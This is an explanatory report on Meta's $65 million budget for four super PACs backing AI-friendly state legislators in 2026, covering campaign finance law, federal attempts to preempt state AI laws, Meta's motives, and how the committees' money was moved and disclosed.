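# Meta's $65 million in super PAC money for AI-friendly state politicians in 2026

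## Super PACs and the contest over who regulates AI

In February 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had budgeted $65 million, its largest election investment to date, to help elect state politicians friendly to the artificial intelligence industry. The money was for four political committees known as super PACs, which started working in Texas and Illinois. Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, cites a second *Times* report that two of the committees returned $25 million to Meta in July and August.

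In September 2025, Meta gave $45 million to American Technology Excellence Project, the umbrella committee for states other than California. It gave another $20 million that year to Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California (META California). The other two committees are Forge the Future Project, which backs Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which backs Democrats. Meta budgeted and handed over the full $65 million, but the committees spent less than that on races. The umbrella committee later refunded $22 million and META California refunded $3 million, leaving at most $40 million of Meta's money for all expenses, including advertising and staff.

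### What a super PAC may do

A super PAC is a political action committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It makes independent expenditures, paying for advertisements, mail or canvassing for or against a candidate.

A donation goes into the candidate's account, and most states cap it. California lets a company give a legislative candidate up to $5,900 for the primary and another $5,900 for the general election. If Meta had given the maximum in both elections to one candidate for each of the 100 seats up in 2026 (80 in the Assembly and 20 in the Senate), it would have spent about $1.2 million. Its transfer to META California was roughly seventeen times that. Texas bars corporations from giving to candidates, as federal law does in races for Congress and the presidency, so a company that wants to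 spend its own money supporting a Texas legislator has to do so independently of the campaign.

Two court rulings from 2010 opened this route. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to distribute it during the 2008 primaries, when federal law restricted corporate spending on such material. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the government may not limit what corporations spend independently on elections. The majority reasoned that the government may restrict political money only to prevent corruption, meaning the exchange of money for official favors, and that spending without any arrangement with the candidate does not allow such an exchange.

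That ruling covered a corporation's own spending. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission*, all nine judges of a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the federal limit on contributions to groups that only spend independently of candidates. They reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can contributions to those groups. The government did not appeal that holding. In 2012, in a case from Montana, the Supreme Court applied *Citizens United* to state elections as well.

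This reasoning depends on the spending being independent, and the rules are somewhat loose about what counts as independent. For example, a federal candidate may post video footage and preferred talking points on a public web page, where a super PAC may find them. However, the courts left disclosure requirements in place. Super PACs have to name their donors, which is why there are records of Meta's spending.

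Where a committee discloses its money depends on how it registers. A federal committee reports to the Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign finance in races for Congress and the presidency. A state committee reports to that state's own agency, such as the Texas Ethics Commission or the Illinois State Board of Elections, under that state's deadlines and definitions. State law often uses a different name for a super PAC, such as "independent expenditure committee." A 527 organization, named for a section of the tax code, is a tax-exempt political group that reports its donors and spending to the Internal Revenue Service. This form suits a group that works on elections in several states, because it can collect money centrally and pass it to committees in each one. It also makes the money harder to trace, because researchers may have to match an IRS filing with one in Texas or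 Illinois.

### Small electorates

A few hundred thousand dollars is a modest sum in a race for Congress but an enormous one in a state legislative primary. A congressional district holds about 760,000 people, a Texas House district about 194,000 and an Illinois House district about 109,000. In March 2022, only about 18 percent of registered Texans voted in either party's primary. The Republican contest for governor drew about 1.95 million votes, an average of 13,000 for each of the 150 state House districts. At that turnout, an outside group that spends $500,000 in one district spends about $38 per Republican primary voter, compared with 26 cents if it spends the same sum across the whole state.

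Many districts are safe for one party, so the primary decides who will hold the seat. A donor who cares about one issue, and not which party wins, can therefore back Republicans in some districts and Democrats in others, and spend little on general elections.

AI companies have used this opening, though federal races still attract more of the industry's money. By August 2026, more than $20 million in AI money had reached state-level races, most of it from Meta and Google, according to a Tech Oversight Project count reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). The Tech Oversight Project is an advocacy group that campaigns against large technology companies, but it built its count alongside a library of more than 175 advertisements that anyone can check. Tech Influence Watch, a separate tracker run by the technology writer Molly White, put AI-focused spending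 on federal races at $55.5 million by the same month. The state money went mainly to Alabama, California, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Ohio, South Dakota and Texas. The researchers found that most of the advertisements, federal and state, did not raise AI as an issue.

### How states came to write the rules

State legislators attracted this attention because Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on how companies may build or sell AI systems. It has passed only narrow laws, such as a 2025 act against publishing intimate images without consent, including those made with AI. Jenkins notes that states have led on AI regulation for three years. In 2025, legislators in all fifty states introduced AI bills, many hundreds in total, and 38 states enacted around 100 measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures.

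Three kinds of state law matter most here. Safety disclosure laws, which California and New York enacted in 2025 and Illinois legislators passed in 2026, require developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Laws on chatbots and children require companies to tell users that they are talking to software and to protect minors from sexual content and encouragement to harm themselves. Data center laws cover the electricity and water the buildings use and the tax breaks they receive, and some legislators have proposed a moratorium on new data centers.

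AI companies call the result a patchwork of differing state laws that they must obey at once. They argue that fifty regimes would slow development and give China an advantage, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), and they ask for a single national framework instead. The burden is real for a firm that offers one model to the whole country, since in practice it may have to build for the strictest state. Defenders of the state laws answer that Congress has offered nothing to replace them, so removing them would leave no rules at all.

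### The attempts at preemption

Preemption is a federal law's power, under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, to override state laws on the same subject. Congress can preempt state law explicitly, or a court can find that a state law is preempted because it conflicts with a federal one. Both require a federal law, and there is very little federal law on AI.

The most sweeping attempt came in the spring of 2025, when House Republicans put a clause into President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, supporters tied the ban to federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors objected, a compromise for a five-year ban fell apart, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. The margin somewhat overstates the opposition, because senators who had championed the ban also voted to remove it once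 the compromise had collapsed. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republicans in Congress were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws. That effort, centered on the annual defense bill, also failed.

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. He told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order can direct federal lawyers and attach conditions to some federal money, but it cannot repeal a state statute. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made that argument against each of the administration's moves, and Broadband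 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the sequence. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement, under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

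No court had tested these theories by late November, but Colorado had already scaled back its AI law. The state's 2024 AI Act was among the broadest in the country, and both the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over it. Before any judge ruled, legislators replaced the act with a lighter law centered on consumer notices, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026. Butler's group complained that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements." Colorado had been amending the act before the suits, so the suits may not have caused the change. The episode does show that a state can scale back its AI law without a federal statute overriding it.

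Congress moved toward narrower proposals. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would also impose federal duties, including incident reports, outside verification and whistleblower protections (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, objected in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling."

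Her image describes the main choice in drafting any such law. Under a ceiling, no state may ask for more than Congress does. Under a floor, every company must meet the federal minimum, and a state may add to it. If Congress gave developers fifteen days to report a dangerous incident, New York could still insist on three days under a floor but not under a ceiling.

In July the two representatives introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act. The largest developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and submit to yearly independent audits, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, states could impose no "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office names the safety laws of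 California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets, although the clause refers to "new" obligations and two of those laws were already on the books. The summary also lists laws that would remain in force, including those that protect minors, those that apply to businesses generally and rules for those who deploy or use AI. Data centers fall outside the three areas. Even if the bill passed as introduced, legislators in states such as California and Illinois would keep much of their power to regulate chatbots and data centers and to protect children.

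The FRONTIER Act did not pass before the election. The House referred it to committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). As the Senate entered its last week before the election, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026).

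Democrats then won both chambers in November. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reported that they have promised action on AI when they take over in January 2027. On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper's office (2026) released a letter in which the Colorado Democrat complained to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen that the Senate "is acting too slowly" and said that the next majority leader should have a plan for regulation on day one. He asked for outside evaluation of AI models and clear rules to hold companies accountable, but did not mention state laws. The same day, Trahan published a revised outline of her bill that calls for "floor preemption." Broadband Breakfast explains that states could keep laws more protective than the federal one, while the federal law would override weaker ones. The outline leaves open who would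 judge which laws are more protective.

A federal floor would give the industry less than it wants, because companies would still face different duties in different states. Trump could also veto it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress toward lighter rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which in a full Senate is 67 votes. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats there.

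## Why Meta turned from small donations to a $65 million budget

Before 2025, Meta spent heavily on lobbying and gave fairly little to candidates. The company, then called Facebook, set up a corporate PAC in 2011 because it could not give its own money to candidates for Congress. A corporate PAC collects voluntary donations from employees and may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. Meta says on its political engagement page that its PAC considers, among other things, whether a candidate agrees with the company's views, Meta's presence in the state or district, and "political balance."

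From 2021 to 2026, the PAC gave $663,200 to 148 current members of Congress, according to contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc*. Republicans received 52 percent of the money and Democrats 46 percent. The median was $3,000 for Democrats and $2,500 for Republicans, and Pete Aguilar, a California Democrat in the House leadership, received the most, at $15,000. Donations of this size may help a lobbyist get a meeting, but they will rarely decide an election. The $65 million budget was 98 times the PAC's total for all 148 members. ProPublica's *Meta Platforms, Inc. Pac* lists no independent expenditures for the 2024 cycle, so the PAC, unlike a super PAC, was not running its own advertisements for or against candidates.

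Executives also gave in their own names, and the best known of these donors was Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer until 2022. Before the 2018 midterms, she gave $25,000 to Women Vote!, a super PAC that supports Democratic women who favor abortion rights, and the legal maximum of $5,400 each to Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had given $5,000 in that cycle, all to the company's PAC, according to the conservative Free Beacon. Puck's *Sheryl Sandberg Whips Out the Checkbook* reported that Sandberg later gave Women Vote! another $100,000.

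The personal giving continued after she left. Molly White's site Citation Needed counts about $909,000 from Meta's PAC and its employees to 176 federal recipients, nearly all of it in 2025 and 2026. Brian Rice, the vice president for public policy who announced the super PACs, gave to Democrats, including $10,000 to the party's House campaign committee. Joel Kaplan, the chief global affairs officer, gave almost entirely to Republicans.

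Zuckerberg's own largest contribution to an election came in 2020, when he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave about $400 million to nonprofits that helped local election offices run the vote during the pandemic. Republicans called the grants "Zuckerbucks" and accused him of favoring Democrats. In July 2024 Donald Trump used the nickname in a post threatening to jail people for election fraud, according to ABC News' *Meta donates $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund*. That December, Meta gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. It had given nothing to his first inauguration in 2017 or to Joe Biden's in 2021, according to Axios' *Meta gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund* (2024).

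Meta spent far more on lobbying than on its small donations. It spent $24.2 million on federal lobbying in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). In 2025 it spent $26.29 million, its highest total since it first hired federal lobbyists in 2009. It had 89 lobbyists that year, about one for every six members of Congress. The 2025 figures come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, by Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics. No other company in any industry spent as much that year, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

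Meta's new super PAC budget, meant to influence who won office, equaled about two and a half years of lobbying at the 2025 rate, and Meta did not fund it by cutting back in Washington. The company spent $7.1 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, about $900,000 less than a year earlier, Fortune (2026) reported. It spent nearly $6 million in the second quarter, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The total for the half year was about $13 million, compared with roughly $14 million in the first half of 2025.

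### From August 2025 to February 2026

Meta announced its California committee in August 2025, less than two months after the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws. State legislators had introduced more than 50 AI bills that year, and a Meta spokesperson said California's "regulatory environment could stifle innovation, block AI progress" and endanger the state's lead in technology. Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates* also included a reply from Governor Gavin Newsom's office, which said California had become a center of innovation by welcoming new technology and that growth needed "appropriate guardrails to protect the public."

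In the same month, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced $100 million for a political committee opposed to strict AI rules. Instead of joining them, Meta created its own committees and focused them on races for state office.

On September 23, Meta announced its umbrella committee, American Technology Excellence Project. Spokesperson Rachel Holland said the company was putting in "tens of millions" but would not say where the committee would work first, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025).

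The full amount became widely known in early February 2026, when Politico reported that Meta had put $65 million into the two committees. The opening of that story appears in AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates*. On February 18 the *New York Times* reported the same total but listed four committees. The two accounts are consistent because the Republican and Democratic committees drew on money Meta had already given. Meta had announced the California and umbrella committees. According to *Paying for Power*, an essay by Adu, a policy intern at Issue One, Meta did not announce all four, and some came to light only through disclosure filings. Meta's website now names all of them.

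### The reasons Meta gave

Rice said the umbrella committee was a response to a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" that threatened American innovation and investment in AI. He said state lawmakers were "uniquely positioned to ensure that America remains a global technology leader." Holland said that states had introduced 1,100 technology proposals in 2025, and that badly written ones could hurt the country in its race with China.

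The company said it would back candidates of either party who supported defending American technology companies, advancing AI, and "putting parents in charge" of how their children use apps and AI. Brian Baker, a Republican strategist Meta chose to help run the committee, spoke mostly about foreign competition. In a statement to CIO Dive, he asked for legislators who would not "cede" the country's technological future "to global adversaries."

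The phrase about parents refers to Meta's proposal for a law requiring app stores to check a user's age and get a parent's approval before a child downloads an app. Meta argues that parents could then manage everything in one place, whereas differing laws are "cumbersome for parents" and protect teenagers unevenly. The proposal would also move much of the legal duty from Meta to Apple and Google, which run the two main app stores. Utah and Texas passed laws of this kind in 2025. According to contributions.fyi, six lobbying reports filed for Meta between January 2025 and September 2026 mention the App Store Accountability Act, a bill in Congress.

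None of these reasons was new in 2025, so they don't explain the timing very well. The stalemate in Congress probably does. Axios pointed out that the stalemate helped technology lobbyists in Washington, where few bills pass, but that the same approach would be harder in statehouses, "where bills often pass a lot more easily." Alla Valente, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CIO Dive that statehouses had replaced Washington as the "sphere of influence" for AI policy. When the Senate rejected the moratorium, Meta lost its best chance of dealing with fifty legislatures at once. The order of events is consistent with the vote prompting Meta's decision, but no internal document shows that it did.

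### What Meta had at stake

Meta says it is investing "hundreds of billions of dollars" in AI. When reporting its third-quarter 2025 results, Meta (2025) told investors that its computing needs had grown beyond its expectations of three months earlier and that it would "invest aggressively" in its own buildings and in rented capacity. In January 2026 it forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year. Its annual revenue is about $200 billion, so it takes in $65 million roughly every three hours.

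State governments affect the return on that investment. A legislature can exempt servers from sales tax or end the exemption, and it writes the law that regulators follow in deciding what a data center pays for power. Meta had built relationships with local business groups and state lawmakers before it had super PACs. In 2025 it worked with groups including the chambers of commerce of Altoona, Iowa; Prineville, Oregon; New Albany, Ohio; and Eagle Mountain, Utah, all places where it has data centers. It also worked with the Innovation and Technology Caucus of the Texas House.

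Bills about children threaten Meta's older business, which earns money by showing people advertisements while they use Facebook and Instagram. State laws that restrict recommendation feeds for minors, or require a parent's consent for an account, reduce the time young people spend there. AI has also become a child-safety issue. In August 2025, shortly before Meta announced its California committee, Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that had allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. After that, legislators concerned about chatbots might well sponsor the same bills as those concerned about children.

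Meta was also lobbying in Washington on both subjects. Its disclosures for the last quarter of 2025 cover bills on children's online safety, AI regulation and exports of AI chips, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

Meta then lost two court cases in two days. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young user with products designed to be addictive. A day earlier, Meta was ordered to pay $375 million in civil penalties in New Mexico for endangering children. The Los Angeles judgment against Meta was only $4.2 million, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *$653 million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists*, but Adu describes the case as the first of nearly 2,000 in that court alone. If each ended with the same award, Meta would owe more than $8 billion, though this only indicates the scale because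 the cases differ and appeals may change the outcome.

Meta transferred the money months before the verdicts, so they cannot explain the budget, but the lawsuits themselves could have played a part, since New Mexico had sued in 2023. Adu argues that the industry's committees exist to "stave off accountability." This is plausible, but Adu offers no direct evidence of Meta's intentions and wrongly assigns to Meta a committee called Think Big, which belongs to the network that Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman fund. Issue One alleges more specifically that Meta tried to add language to a children's safety bill in Congress that would have given the industry complete immunity from claims over child safety and privacy. If that is right, Meta was seeking protection from the lawsuits through legislation. State legislators matter too, because they decide whether families can sue under state law and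 how much they can recover.

### Does a patchwork burden AI companies?

Meta's count of 1,100 proposals is weak evidence of a regulatory burden because most bills never become law. States enacted around 100 AI measures in 2025, roughly one for every eleven proposals Meta counted. Many of those measures cover state agencies, deceptive election videos or intimate images, and place few duties on companies that develop general AI models.

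Better evidence comes from places where a company has had to change a product for one state. In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy without a licensed professional. That spring, Utah had allowed mental health chatbots if they tell users that they are software and follow rules on privacy and advertising. A company that offers therapy through such a chatbot in Utah has to withdraw or rebuild it in Illinois, and has to work out where each user is.

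Illinois and Texas have unusually strict laws on biometric data, such as scans of a person's face. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit by Illinois users over its photo-tagging feature, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over similar claims. Together, the settlements cost more than thirty times the super PAC budget. In 2022, Meta also switched off some augmented reality filters in those two states only. Meta therefore has reason to pay attention to who sits in the Illinois and Texas legislatures.

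But the settlements show the cost of strict laws more than the cost of inconsistent ones. Illinois requires companies to get consent before they collect a faceprint. If Congress had applied the same rule nationwide, Meta would have had a single standard to follow but might have paid much more. A strict national rule should satisfy a company that objects to inconsistency, but not one that objects to strictness. Meta has cited both problems in its statements, but it directed the money to candidates who "embrace AI development," a criterion that reflects their views on regulation and has little to do with whether their state's laws match those of other states.

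In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, estimated that separate privacy laws in all fifty states would cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. The estimate concerns privacy laws, not AI laws, and assumes that every state would pass its own. Meta also names the foundation among the organizations it works with. The basic reasoning is still sound, because each new law means more legal review, records and staff time, even when its requirements are light. A startup with ten employees may have no lawyer, whereas Meta can afford to follow every state's rules, so the argument against a patchwork of state laws is stronger for small companies than for Meta.

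Defenders of state laws reply that the important ones overlap. The safety laws of California and New York, for example, ask the largest developers for much the same things. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents and New York gives them 72 hours, but a company that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines. It would still have to deal with two agencies and two sets of definitions, which is a modest nuisance for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. Lucas Hansen, who founded the nonprofit CivAI, told CIO Dive that he found it "a bit surprising" how hard AI companies were fighting state rules, because the requirements were not stringent.

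States can also reduce the differences between their laws by copying one another. According to *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI's top strategist has called this state-by-state route "reverse federalism," even as the company's president helps to fund a super PAC that wants Congress to override the states. Meta's app store proposal depends on the same route. Meta has supported it even though each state that adopts it adds another law with its own definitions and effective date, so the company evidently tolerates some variation when it likes the policy.

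The other reply to Meta's complaint about inconsistent state laws is that states act because Congress has not. A legislator in Springfield or Austin who heard from parents about chatbots could wait for Congress or write a bill. Meta's complaint is therefore partly about Congress's inaction, which state legislators cannot fix. They can only pass fewer laws, weaker laws, or laws that resemble those of other states.

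Hansen explained the spending as preparation, because the companies expected the public to demand far more of them before long. This explanation fits the evidence better than the cost of existing laws does. In September 2025 few state AI laws placed heavy duties on Meta, but its investments would take years to pay off, and many of the legislators elected in 2026 would vote on the states' next proposals.

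## The four super PACs and how money moves between them

Meta paid its $65 million into two of the four committees, META California and American Technology Excellence Project. American Technology Excellence Project was meant to act as a central fund for the other two, which are partisan. All four are 527 organizations.

| Committee | Supports | Where | Started | Money received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
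| META California | Either party | California | August 2025 | $20 million in 2025 |
| American Technology Excellence Project | Either party | Other states | September 2025 | $45 million in September 2025 |
| Forge the Future Project | Republicans | Texas first | November 2025 | $2.75 million in January–March 2026 |
| Making Our Tomorrow | Democrats | Illinois first | November 2025 | $2.75 million in January–March 2026 |

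### Who runs them

Two Meta vice presidents for public policy, Greg Maurer and Brian Rice, were to be the California committee's principal officers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta launches super PAC focused on AI-friendly candidates*. The law allows this because a super PAC must be independent of candidates but not of its donor.

In the other states, Meta relied more on consultants. Republican strategist Brian Baker ran American Technology Excellence Project with help from the Democratic consulting firm Hilltop Public Solutions, according to Engadget's *Meta to launch national super PAC against AI regulation*. Baker also worked on the Republican side for Forge the Future, whose treasurer is Khaki Brownlow. Peter Kauffman was the spokesman for Making Our Tomorrow.

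Meta also had a direct role in the Democratic committee, alongside the consultants. Follow the Money IL's *Making Our Tomorrow*, a page that compiles Illinois campaign filings, lists Rice as the committee's chair and Nhi Pham of San Francisco as its treasurer. Rice therefore had a formal post in two of the four committees.

Meta says its head of global policy oversees all political contributions and a board committee of independent directors oversees the policy behind them, but neither arrangement settles who picks the candidates. In September 2025, Meta told Tina Nguyen of The Verge that it would work out who had the final say in California once the super PAC was running. It had also not decided whether to use its own social media products to promote the candidates it backed, she wrote in *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals* (2025).

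### From Meta to the partisan committees

The Republican and Democratic committees were to draw on the umbrella committee's $45 million, so adding their receipts to the $65 million total counts the same dollars twice. Money that the umbrella committee passes to Forge the Future becomes election spending only when Forge the Future buys advertising or mail with it. Counting both the transfer and the purchase as spending would also count the money twice.

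The two partisan committees began reporting to the Internal Revenue Service two days apart in November 2025, and neither raised or spent any money that year. Each took in $2.75 million in the first quarter of 2026. Forge the Future spent $1.36 million by March 31, according to ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project*, and its Democratic counterpart spent $694,332, according to ProPublica's *Making Our Tomorrow*. The identical receipts suggest that one funder was splitting its money evenly between the parties. Together they received $5.5 million, equal to about 12 percent of what Meta had given the umbrella, and spent just over $2 million.

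Both also had to report to the states where they worked. Forge the Future told Texas that it had received $1.365 million in February, according to Texas Scorecard, a conservative news site. Making Our Tomorrow registered in Illinois on February 11, received $750,000 the next day and began spending on February 18. By March 9 it had made 39 payments worth $561,032, all to the firm Progressive Campaign Solutions.

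The Illinois money is probably part of the $2.75 million that Making Our Tomorrow reported to the IRS, since the two sets of records appear to come from one organization reporting to two agencies. Pham is treasurer in both, and spending of $561,032 by March 9 fits within a total of $694,332 by the end of the month.

In both states, the committees named Meta as the donor, not American Technology Excellence Project. They may have been reporting the original source of money that came through that umbrella group, or Meta may have paid them directly. If Meta made those two state payments on top of its earlier gifts, its total would be about $67 million. If everything the two committees reported to the IRS for the quarter was also additional, the total would be $70.5 million. The *Times* was still using $65 million in October, when it reported the refunds, so the simplest explanation is that Meta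 treated these payments as part of its original budget. In either case, the possible error is less than a tenth of the total.

### Conflicting accounts of the same money

The umbrella's role explains most of the differences in how news reports described these committees, including why Politico counted two super PACs and the *Times* counted four. Meta's own count also grew; an earlier version of its political engagement page named only two "newly formed" organizations.

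Other accounts misstate where the money went. A Houston Chronicle story, reposted on the blog The Weaker Party (2026), introduced Forge the Future as a super PAC "backed by a $45 million investment" from Meta. The $45 million went to the umbrella PAC, and Forge the Future had received only about 6 percent as much by the end of March. Adding the $45 million to the $65 million would count it twice and produce a false total of $110 million. The opening of Politico's story, as AllSides reproduces it, appears to assign the entire $65 million to candidates in California, but less than a third was for that state.

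Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that the two partisan committees would work on congressional races in Texas and Illinois, but both committees told the IRS that their purpose was to support or oppose "state and local candidates." Adu wrote of "more than $65 million" in "at least four" super PACs, though the records allow more precise figures. A fifth committee, California Leads, has money from both Meta and Google and is not part of the $65 million.

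Accounts also disagree about whether Meta funded its California committee in July or August 2025, though the total is the same either way. August is more likely. Nguyen says the committee became public in late August, and California requires a new committee to register within ten days of raising $2,000. If Meta had sent millions of dollars in July, the committee would probably have registered earlier.

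### Why Meta did not share a super PAC

Companies often give to super PACs but rarely create their own. Airbnb, which set one up for New York's 2025 mayoral race, and Uber, which has several, are exceptions. The cryptocurrency industry pooled its money in super PACs that were among the biggest spenders in 2024. Leading the Future, the network funded by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, followed that model. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that favors stricter campaign finance rules, told Nguyen that Meta could bring in partners but would then give up the control it has as the sole funder.

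Meta benefits from controlling its super PACs because its interests differ from those of other AI companies. For instance, a legislator could support AI development in general but oppose Meta's app store proposal, and a committee that depended on several technology companies might have trouble deciding whether to support that legislator. Meta also faces lawsuits and legislation over children's use of social media that do not concern a company selling only AI models.

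Some observers suspected a more personal reason. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said she did not think the other companies had invited Meta, and she pointed to Mark Zuckerberg's attempts to hire away their researchers with offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Dave Kasten, head of policy at the AI research group Palisade Research, also thought this was likely. Both were guessing, and Leading the Future did not answer when Nguyen asked whether it had invited Meta. Kasten also suggested that Zuckerberg simply prefers to work this way, and there is some precedent for that. In 2022 Meta was the main funder of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that fought antitrust bills in Congress.

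Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so in practice he controls the company's committees. Rick Hasen, an election law professor at UCLA, called the California committee "a way for [Zuckerberg] to spend the company's money on his political choices." By contrast, Elon Musk spent more than $235 million of his own money on the 2024 elections. Meta says on its website that its executives' personal preferences do not influence its contributions. Outsiders have no good way to check this, since disclosure laws require committees to report their payments but not the reasons for them.

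The law also does not hold the committees to the purpose Meta announced. Hasen told Nguyen that Zuckerberg could use the California committee for causes other than electing candidates who favor AI. Ballot measures are one possibility. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and three delivery companies spent more than $180 million on Proposition 22, which let them treat their drivers as independent contractors.

### A committee for each party

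Republicans control the Texas legislature and Democrats control the Illinois legislature, so a company that wants influence in both states needs allies in both parties. It could fund both from a single committee, but primary voters tend to distrust a group that also helps the other side, and a rival candidate could use the connection in an advertisement. Political consultants also usually work for only one party, and they know its donors, voters and local officials.

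Leading the Future is set up the same way. In the first quarter of 2026 it gave $5 million to American Mission, which backs Republicans, and $5 million to Think Big, which backs Democrats, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Equal funding lets a donor tell each party that it does not favor the other. The committees can still spend unequally, and by the end of March Forge the Future had spent about twice as much as Making Our Tomorrow.

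A Republican candidate in Texas can truthfully say that the group supporting him backs no Democrats, but his opponent can reply that the same company is paying to support Democrats in Illinois. In California, Meta did not separate the parties, and its committee promised to back candidates "regardless of party," according to Fox Business. All candidates for a California legislative seat appear on the same primary ballot and the top two advance, so there is no Republican or Democratic primary where a one-party label would help. If Meta had set up a committee for each party, California would also have required both to carry Meta's name.

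The committees preferred incumbents and candidates for open seats, where the current member is not running. Incumbents usually win, and they already have votes and committee posts. Helping one who would have won anyway may still earn Meta some goodwill. If Meta backs a challenger who loses, it makes an enemy of someone who votes on its bills. Open seats carry less of this risk. The candidates are often little known, so outside advertising can have more effect, and the winner may hold the seat for many years.

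The preference for incumbents is also relevant to the fear that such money intimidates legislators. Haworth told Nguyen that the threat to a politician was that a technology company would pay "to help your opponent win." A committee that mostly supports incumbents will not often do that. Still, Meta could drop this strategy at any time, and a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a strict AI bill might worry about the money even if the committees had never spent any against an incumbent.

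### What voters could find out, and when

Meta's committees did not appear in the Federal Election Commission's records. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found that corporate spending on federal elections in this cycle had already passed the 2024 total of $461 million by 12 percent. It noted that this spending did not include Meta's $65 million, which went to committees outside the federal system.

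The IRS records cover the whole country but appear slowly. In odd-numbered years a 527 organization may report twice a year, with the second report due at the end of January, so Meta's September transfer to the umbrella committee could go unreported for more than four months. Politico's story about the full $65 million came out in early February. In election years these groups can choose to report quarterly, but the first report was not due until April 15, after the primaries in Texas on March 3 and Illinois on March 17. Before either primary, the IRS records of the two partisan committees showed only zeros. The schedule also delayed news of the summer refunds, which the *Times* reported on October 16, the day after third-quarter reports were due.

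Texas voters could identify Meta's involvement more easily because state law requires a political committee's name to include any corporation that establishes, administers or controls it. Forge the Future therefore registered there as "Forge the Future Project with Meta," and its registration lists Meta as its "controlling entity." Political advertisements in Texas must also say who paid for them, so an attentive viewer could connect one to Meta without looking anything up.

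The amounts were harder to learn before people voted. Texas committees on the regular schedule report their finances 30 days and 8 days before an election. Forge the Future received its Texas money in February, too late for the first report. The second was due on February 23, six days after early voting began. Committees can instead report monthly, but the monthly report covering most of February was due on March 5, two days after the primary.

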